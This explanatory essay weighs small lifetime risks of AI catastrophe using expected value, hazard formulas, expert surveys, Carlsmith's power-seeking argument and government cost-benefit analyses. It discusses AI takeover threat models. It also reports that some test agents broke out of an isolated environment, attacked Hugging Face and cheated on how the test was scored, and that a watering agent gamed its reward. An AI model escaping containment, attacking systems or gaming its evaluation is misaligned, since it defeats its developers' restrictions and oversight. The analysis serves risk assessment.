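# Why a Small Chance of AI Catastrophe in One's Own Lifetime Can Still Matter

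## The question, the terms and a worked example

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe by accident, through misuse, or because a system more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs and takes control. Estimates of its likelihood differ enormously, and many people who take the danger seriously still think that AI will probably not kill them. Suppose such a person puts the chance that it will at a few per cent or less. Any measure that lowers this chance requires some sacrifice, such as higher taxes, slower progress on useful products, or a career in safety research instead of a better-paid one. Why should this person accept any such sacrifice?

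An AI catastrophe can be worth guarding against even if it probably won't happen in one's own lifetime. People buy smoke alarms for houses that probably won't burn down, and whether an alarm is worth buying depends on the chance of a fire, the size of the loss, how much the alarm reduces that loss, and the price. A separate reason for concern is the possible harm to others, including one's children, the other 8 billion people alive, and everyone who might live later. These two reasons rest on different facts and values, and arguments about AI risk often fail to separate them.

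### Three claims

Three claims need separating:

- The lifetime claim: what happens within a decision-maker's own lifetime should dominate their judgement about AI risk. Its opponents hold that it should not.
- The small-probability claim: the argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future largely determine which of our actions are best, survives when the probabilities are small.
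- The descendants claim: most decision-makers care what happens to their descendants.

The lifetime claim is moral, so no survey could settle it, but surveys and observed behaviour bear directly on the descendants claim, which is empirical. The small-probability claim is partly normative, because it depends on a rule for choosing under uncertainty and a view about the value of future lives, and partly empirical, because it depends on how large the risk is and how far anyone can reduce it.

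People's love for their grandchildren does not show that they ought to love them, let alone that they ought to care about strangers in the year 5000. But what people do care about still matters, especially in a democracy. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that no democratic government could sustain a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, because most citizens care only to a limited degree whether those generations exist.

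One can also reject longtermism and still want to act. *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022) disputes the philosophy but fully agrees that society should prepare for near-term risks. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that talking about future generations is an inefficient way to make people worry about something that may soon kill them and everyone they know. William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, defended the longtermist message in a comment under Alexander's post, but granted that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

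All of this assumes that something useful can be done. In the discussion under *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, one commenter argues that a 1% chance of extinction in their lifetime, from a problem that fewer than 500 people work on, is reason enough to act. Another replies that there must also be a good plan for lowering the 1%, and that many people in the field think incautious work would raise it. The second commenter is right that a plan is needed, because the benefit of an action depends on how many percentage points of risk it removes. If nobody can reduce a risk, even a large one, there is no reason to spend money trying.

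### Catastrophe and expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of 0.8 years. A person facing that risk would lose either 40 years or none, but the 0.8 figure helps compare it with other gambles. Decision theorists disagree about whether expected value is still a good way to compare gambles when the probabilities are very small.

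A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity; Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gave the standard definition of the concept, and its categories include futures in which humanity survives but stagnates permanently.

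The two kinds of event only partly overlap. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation, even after many millennia. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives a dictatorship that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world as one example of an existential catastrophe without extinction. This is the reverse case, since such a dictatorship might kill few people. Someone who asks only "will AI kill me?" ignores such outcomes, however bad they would be to live under.

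### Whose lives count

The size of the loss depends on whose losses the decision-maker counts. Four circles of concern are enough for most purposes: oneself, one's family, everyone alive, and all future people. Bostrom's classification of risks has a similar scale, from "personal" through "local" and "global" to "pan-generational", but it describes how many people a disaster would affect, not how many of them the decision-maker counts. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same scope on Bostrom's scale even if the decision-maker cared only about themselves.

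On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In the version used for AI policy, that person must already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, on which the good lives of people who may come to exist also count in favour of an outcome.

A comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Bostrom's 2013 article, shows how far apart the two views can be. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only the people alive at the time count, extinction is about one per cent worse than the 99% war. Parfit thought the loss in going from the 99% war to extinction was far greater than the loss in going from peace to the 99% war, because extinction would also remove all the history that might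 have followed.

Descendants can fall on both sides of this line. On a person-affecting view, a living daughter counts, but her unborn children count only through her own wish to have them and see them thrive. Caring about grandchildren doesn't make someone a longtermist either. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, suggest that the far future begins about 100 years after a decision is made, and most people's grandchildren will have lived most of their lives by then.

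The events that worry longtermists may be close. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* distinguishes between trying to influence events a century or more away and paying attention to the long-term effects of events that may come much sooner. The word "longtermism" can bring either to mind. An AI takeover 10 or 20 years from now would be an event of the second kind. It would fall within the lifetimes of most people now alive and could determine whether anyone lives after them.

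### From a yearly risk to a lifetime risk

A person's lifetime risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens before they would have died of other causes. It depends on how many years they have left and on the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in any one year if none has happened yet.

Call the yearly hazard r and suppose it stays constant. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − r)^n. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in those n years is therefore

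1 − (1 − r)^n

An annual risk that looks negligible can become noticeable over a working life. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without a catastrophe is 0.999^40, or about 96.1%, which leaves a risk of 3.9%. Over 1,000 years, the same hazard gives a cumulative risk of 63%.

The formula can also convert a risk per century into a risk per decade. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates that together imply a 17% risk of global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war over the next century. They solve 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17% and get about 1.85% per decade. A global catastrophe, as they define it, could leave up to 4 billion of 9 billion people alive, so they multiply by 5/9 to get a given person's chance of dying in one, which is roughly 1% per decade. They estimate that this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

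Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation, but Shulman and Thornley give reasons to doubt that the hazard is constant. The most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, and people may be better prepared by then. If the danger is concentrated in a few decades, the 1,000-year figure is far too high, though the 40-year figure may be too low.

A person's lifetime risk of AI catastrophe can be small because the annual risk is low or because they have few years left to live. Someone with 8 years to live and an annual risk of 0.1% has a lifetime risk of about 0.8%, and so does someone with 40 years to live and an annual risk of 0.02%. But at those rates, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 63% in the older person's world and about 18% in the younger person's. "It probably won't happen to me" should therefore reassure other people only if the speaker is relying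 on a low annual risk rather than on their own age.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, seems to have made the statement about age. According to the news aggregator Briefly's *'Godfather of AI' says he's 'glad' to be 77*, he put the chance that AI seizes control at 10 to 20%, and was glad to be his age because he would probably not live to see it happen. His estimate is high, but at 77 he has relatively few years left in which a takeover could affect him.

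How much a risk of extinction matters to someone also depends on whom they care about. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who face a yearly chance m of dying individually and a yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish the two, since either one ends their life, and values a benefit t years ahead at (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t of its full worth. For a family line in which births exactly replace deaths, m drops out, leaving (1 − M)^t, because children offset individual deaths but nothing in the model offsets extinction.

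For example, suppose m is 2.5%, which gives an expected 40 years of life without extinction risk, and M is 0.1%. Permanently halving M adds about nine months to the selfish person's expected life but lengthens the family line's expected survival from 1,000 years to 2,000.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that people who come to believe in a higher extinction risk should become more impatient. Impatient people invest less in anything with delayed benefits, including prevention. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk.

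### A worked example

Suppose everyone faces a 2% chance of dying in a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next 30 years, and some measure would halve it. The measure would remove one percentage point of risk in total, or about one chance in 3,000 in each of the 30 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each person knows how many years they would otherwise have left.

If the catastrophe comes, it comes in year 15 on average, so a person with 40 years left would lose an average of 40 − 15 = 25 years. There is a 1% chance that the measure prevents this loss, so the measure is worth 1% of 25 years to them, or three months. A child with 75 years left would lose 60 years on average, and 1% of that is 0.6 years, or about seven months.

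For a person with 8 years left, only 8/30 of the one percentage point, or about 0.27 points, falls within their lifetime. A catastrophe in those 8 years would shorten their life by 4 years on average. The gain is therefore 0.27% of 4 years, or about four days.

| Years left | Lifetime risk without the measure | Lifetime risk with it | Gain in expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53% | 0.27% | about 4 days |
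| 40 | 2% | 1% | about 3 months |
| 75 | 2% | 1% | about 7 months |

The same measure against the same hazard benefits the child more than fifty times as much as the person with 8 years left. *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a post about trading extinction risk against the lives of people now alive, argues that if only present people count, they mostly survive or die together, and the remaining conflict is between age groups.

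That conflict narrows if the person also cares about even a few others. Suppose the person with 8 years left has two children, each with 40 years to live, and three grandchildren, each with 75. The measure adds about two years and four months to the combined life expectancy of these five people, over two hundred times what it adds to the grandparent's own. A grandparent who gives the family any real weight will judge the measure mostly by its effect on them.

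For the whole population, the benefit is measured in deaths prevented rather than days. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million expected deaths. This assumes the population stays constant for 30 years, so some of the people saved are not yet born, and some of today's oldest people will have died of other causes first. The 80 million is an average over two very different outcomes, since the measure has a 99% chance of saving nobody from the catastrophe and a 1% chance of saving 8 billion people.

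The measure's benefit to all future people depends on whether the catastrophe would be existential and on how large the future would otherwise be, and the example specifies neither. The example also leaves out any benefit from AI. If the measure works by delaying AI, and AI would have brought treatments that prolong life, the person with 8 years left could easily lose more than the four days they gain.

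## Forecasts: how likely an AI catastrophe is within a lifetime

The worked example assumed a 2% chance of dying in a catastrophe over 30 years. Published estimates for AI range from practically zero to near certainty, partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. Some people estimate the chance of extinction, some the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and some the chance that people permanently lose control of their future. The periods range from three years to no limit.

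### Surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest large survey, for which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

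The survey asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The blogger Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, including some who answered 100%.

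The question has no deadline, so these answers aren't lifetime risks. They aren't chances of dying either, because disempowered people could stay alive and even prosper, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. People quoting the survey can easily forget the difference between disempowerment and death. For example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building superhuman AI, told an interviewer that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

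AI Impacts kept its survey questions nearly identical from 2016 to 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Among the 1,321 who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

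The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Answers probably cluster on round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of people change their minds. DailyAI reports that in 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents already put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share across three wordings was 51%.

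The mean may matter more than the median in an expected-value calculation, because someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should average all the answers. A minority with very high estimates raises the mean to nearly twice the median.

### Expert panels and forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions of its standing panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That means more than 800 million deaths, a much lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion.

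The institute asked for separate estimates in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

A decision-maker who doesn't know which scenario will come true needs one figure that allows for both. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in 2025 the panel gave rapid progress 23% and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the middle scenario is as safe as the slow one, the overall risk by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or about 4%. If it is as dangerous as the rapid one, the risk is 0.72 × 10% + 0.28 × 2%, or about 8%. The same calculation for 2050 gives 2% to 4%. These estimates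 are rough because medians don't combine exactly, and a commenter under the post disputes reading the 23% and 28% as probabilities of the scenarios.

In a 2022 tournament, the institute put a similar question to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe of this size by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The institute's expert figures are no higher after four years of fast progress in AI, as even the figure for the rapid scenario is now only 10%. But the two groups of experts were different, so the comparison can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

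Estimates are much higher for less severe events. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. An outcome could qualify as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, even if nobody died. Neither figure is much use for estimating a person's chance of dying.

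### Near-certain disaster and the case against it

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, estimated more than 10% by 2070. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays out the six steps of Carlsmith's argument:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
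2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, which pursue the goals people intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until all of humanity has lost power.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six happen is the product of the six probabilities. Someone who gives every step 70% gets 0.7^6, or about 12%. At 60% per step the result is under 5%, and at 90% it is 53%. People who differ moderately on each step can therefore reach very different overall probabilities.

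In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a forecast near the top of the range. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that AI won't stop at the human level, that the goals developers train into a system will stop mattering once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a neural network they have grown rather than designed. But they are nearly certain of catastrophe only if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. A person who accepts the entire argument could still think their own lifetime risk is low if they expect governments to forbid such AI.

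Thorstad doubts steps 3 and 4. Defenders of these steps usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal and that intelligent agents will therefore tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his own aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to care so little about disempowering humanity that they would do it to gain power.

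Thorstad grants that trained systems do pick up unintended goals. In one example, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he thinks such systems are too simple to tell us much about advanced ones. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

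However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These agents broke their developers' restrictions to pursue a narrow goal. That counts against Thorstad's reassurance, though cheating on a test is very different from seeking permanent control of humanity. His objection also does not address other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

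Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the takeover scenario for more practical reasons. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that advances in AI will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The paper compares him with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues also examine 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast interviews, and likewise trace the disputes mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

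Debate doesn't seem to narrow disagreement about AI risk much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics debated at length and stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart on the likelihood of existential catastrophe. One of the best short-term tests they found would, on average, narrow that gap by about one point. The two groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low well-being, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Part of their dispute is apparently about when things will go wrong and how badly, and the timing is crucial to the risk within a lifetime.

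### Estimates after the incidents of 2026

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute collected their answers before the attack on Hugging Face. Since then, several prominent researchers have given alarming estimates. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". His earlier estimate of 10 to 20% was for AI seizing control, so we can't tell from the two figures whether his view has changed.

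Some insiders give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time period given. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The word "now" suggests that he has become more worried, but "meaningful risk" is too vague to show by how much.

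The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That share is no higher than the 51% in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, although the Cybernews sample was much smaller and the question was different. None of these figures compares the same people's answers to the same question before and after July, so the incidents may have changed minds without any published estimate measuring it.

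### The estimates on one scale

The table below converts the estimates with the constant-hazard formula. The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so its row uses an assumed period of 100 years.

| Estimate | Outcome | As given | Per decade | Per 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow progress | Mass death (over 10% of people) | 2% by 2100 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | Mass death (over 10% of people) | 10% by 2100 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
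| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Mass death (over 10% of people) | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Mass death (over 10% of people) | 12% by 2100 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| AI Impacts, 2024, median | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 10%, no deadline | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, with or without extinction | 10% in a century | 1.0% | 4.1% |
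| Carlsmith | Permanent loss of control | over 10% by 2070 | over 2% | over 8% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | over 10% in a decade | over 10% | over 34% |

The conversion probably understates the near-term risk in the institute's rapid scenario, where half of the 10% risk falls before 2050. It may overstate Hubinger's estimate for 40 years, which could be much closer to 10% than to 34% if he thinks the danger is concentrated in the next decade.

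### What such forecasts can and cannot show

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecasts. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey saw an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the surveyors don't know why the gap is so large. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its extinction question.

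Low response rates are another worry. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) notes that only 15% of those invited answered in 2023, and suspects that researchers who weren't worried didn't open the survey. In the latest round the rate was 10%. Even in the extreme case where everyone who didn't answer the extinction question would have said zero, the 1,489 answers, with their mean of 18.2%, would bring the average over all 19,874 invitations to about 1.4%. The sample could also be biased toward lower estimates, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws it.

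Self-selection affects estimates much more among people who seek out the subject. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The interviews in which Irving and other insiders gave their estimates have a similar problem. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that their sample isn't representative.

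Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of earlier AI catastrophes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on human-level AI, so it is hard to know whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered 60 to 80%, and others said that far too little is known for any estimate.

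Forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The AI Impacts respondents' date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Every revision made the date earlier, whereas unbiased forecasters would sometimes make it later. Faster progress doesn't have to mean greater danger, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid. By their reasoning, underestimating progress would mean underestimating the risk.

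A forecast may also be low because the forecaster expects people to act against the risk. A commenter under Hanania's post observes that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Using their estimates to argue against restrictions would then be circular.

Forecasts can agree without independently confirming each other. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, whose answers centred on 10%. The models learned from human writing, which includes many discussions of these surveys, so they may be repeating the human estimate.

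The AI researchers who answer these surveys do not, as a group, dismiss the risk. About three-quarters of the respondents in December 2024 put it at 1% or more. These estimates are weaker evidence than a measured frequency, but a decision-maker who wants to use a figure far below 1% needs an argument for why most of these researchers are wrong.

### A range for "small but non-negligible"

Excluding the individuals who expect disaster within a decade, the estimates in the table range from about 1% to a little over 8% per 40 years, or roughly 0.3% to 2% per decade. That is a fair range for "small but non-negligible". It includes the worked example's 2% over 30 years and Shulman and Thornley's 1% per decade, although their figure also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

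The range for a given person's chance of dying starts lower than the range for a catastrophe happening. A 1.1% risk of a catastrophe over 40 years could mean as little as a 0.1% risk of death for that person, if the catastrophe killed just over 10% of people. If it killed everyone, the two risks would be the same.

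## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, such as those from roads, workplaces and polluted air. Many use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a measure's monetary value to the people it affects and compares the total with its cost. The same method can show whether reducing AI risk is worth paying for, even if it counts only the benefits to people alive today.

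Richard Posner, an American judge, applied this method to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, argued in 2015 that people can have enough reason to confront such threats even if they don't count benefits in the far future. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge both as forerunners and do the calculation for the US government.

### The value of a statistical life

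The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average this would prevent one death among them. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $7 million, though this doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

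Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk (their stated preferences) or by observing what they do. People buy bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags, and employers pay extra for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. If a job pays $1,000 more a year than a similar safe job but carries an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, the workers who take it are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. Shulman and Thornley note that US agencies rely mainly on studies of these wage differences, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

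Both methods have weaknesses. People who answer a hypothetical question don't have to act on their answer, and workers may misjudge the risks of their jobs or have few other jobs to choose from.

The US Department of Transportation first set its value of a statistical life at $2.5 million in 1993 (Gribbin 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). It now lists $9.1 million for 2012, $11.8 million for 2021 and $14.2 million for 2025. The department attributes the increase since 2012 to rising prices and real incomes. Inflation explains only part of the increase between 1993 and 2012, so even for ordinary risks the figure depends heavily on the method and evidence an agency chooses.

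### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley combine three of Toby Ord's estimates to get their 17% risk of global catastrophe per century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war (1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95). From this they derive the 1.85% risk per decade and each American's roughly 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in that time. They then suppose that the US government spends up to $400 billion over a decade on preventive measures that together lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how they convert this reduction into a dollar value, again assuming that a global catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of people.

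| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value discounted at 7% a year | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Share for Americans alive today | 80% of $646 billion | about $517 billion |

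Several of these choices make the package look worse than it probably is. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% is the higher of the two discount rates that US agencies had to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and the whole benefit comes at the end. They count no foreign lives and no benefit from preventing smaller disasters. The 80% in the last row is the share of the saved years of life that would go to people already alive. The rest would go to people born during the decade.

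One choice, however, raises the estimated risk of death. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10% for AI as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths, but his figure covers every existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

This matters less than one might expect, because the table's figures don't depend on the starting risk. The benefit would be the same whether the package cut the risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or from 0.3% to 0.2%. A higher starting risk only makes it easier to believe that the risk could be cut by 0.1 percentage points.

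### The break-even point

Reducing the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today. The package costs $400 billion, so it breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.08 points (0.1 × 400/517), or about 4% of the total 1.85%. It is worth the money if it has at least a 1-in-1,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in everything we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. This thought experiment clarifies the claim but is not evidence for it. Their best guess is 0.5 points, also a judgement. With that figure, an $11.8 million value of life and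 a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

A test of the whole package is mainly a test of spending on pandemics, because preventing them accounts for about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion cost before rounding up. That includes $122 billion for a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Up to $10 billion would go to preventing nuclear war, and up to another $10 billion to AI safety research and AI governance combined.

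The pandemic measures may be worthwhile even if they prevent no global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this would cut the existing risk by a fifth. Arguments about AI cannot start from an observed frequency, as this one does.

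The AI measures cost much less, so they can break even with a much smaller reduction in risk. At $517 billion per 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.002 points, or 1 in 50,000. Ord's 10% per century is roughly 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about one five-hundredth of the AI risk. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate could still support the spending if it removed one-fiftieth of that smaller risk.

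The case for the whole package is weaker if an analyst values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of life in good health, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. If 80% of that benefit goes to people already alive, their share is $330 billion, which is less than the rounded cost and slightly more than the unrounded one. At $50,000 per year, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the whole package costs more than its benefits are worth. Shulman and Thornley reply that this threshold is out of date and has no particular justification, and that many of the individual measures would meet it anyway.

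### Jones's estimate of the right budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the budget should be, rather than whether one package is worth its price, as Shulman and Thornley do. Jones assumes that AI will be developed, whereas his earlier work weighs AI's economic benefits against the danger.

Jones begins with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In response, Americans limited their economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020. Many experts put the risk from AI over the next decade at least as high, so Jones suggests that a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile. He is cautious about the analogy because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. People could also directly lower their own risk of infection by staying at home, but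 they have no similar way to protect themselves from an AI catastrophe.

A second calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. Spread over 20 years, that would be roughly 5% of GDP a year, if the money could remove the whole risk.

Jones then builds a model in which a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and prevention x. The person chooses x to maximise

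u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. More prevention lowers δ(x) but leaves less to consume. At the best choice, one more dollar of prevention gains exactly as much as one less dollar of consumption loses. Jones rewrites this condition as

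s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on prevention, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of the remaining life divided by a year's consumption. He takes v to be 180, since $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

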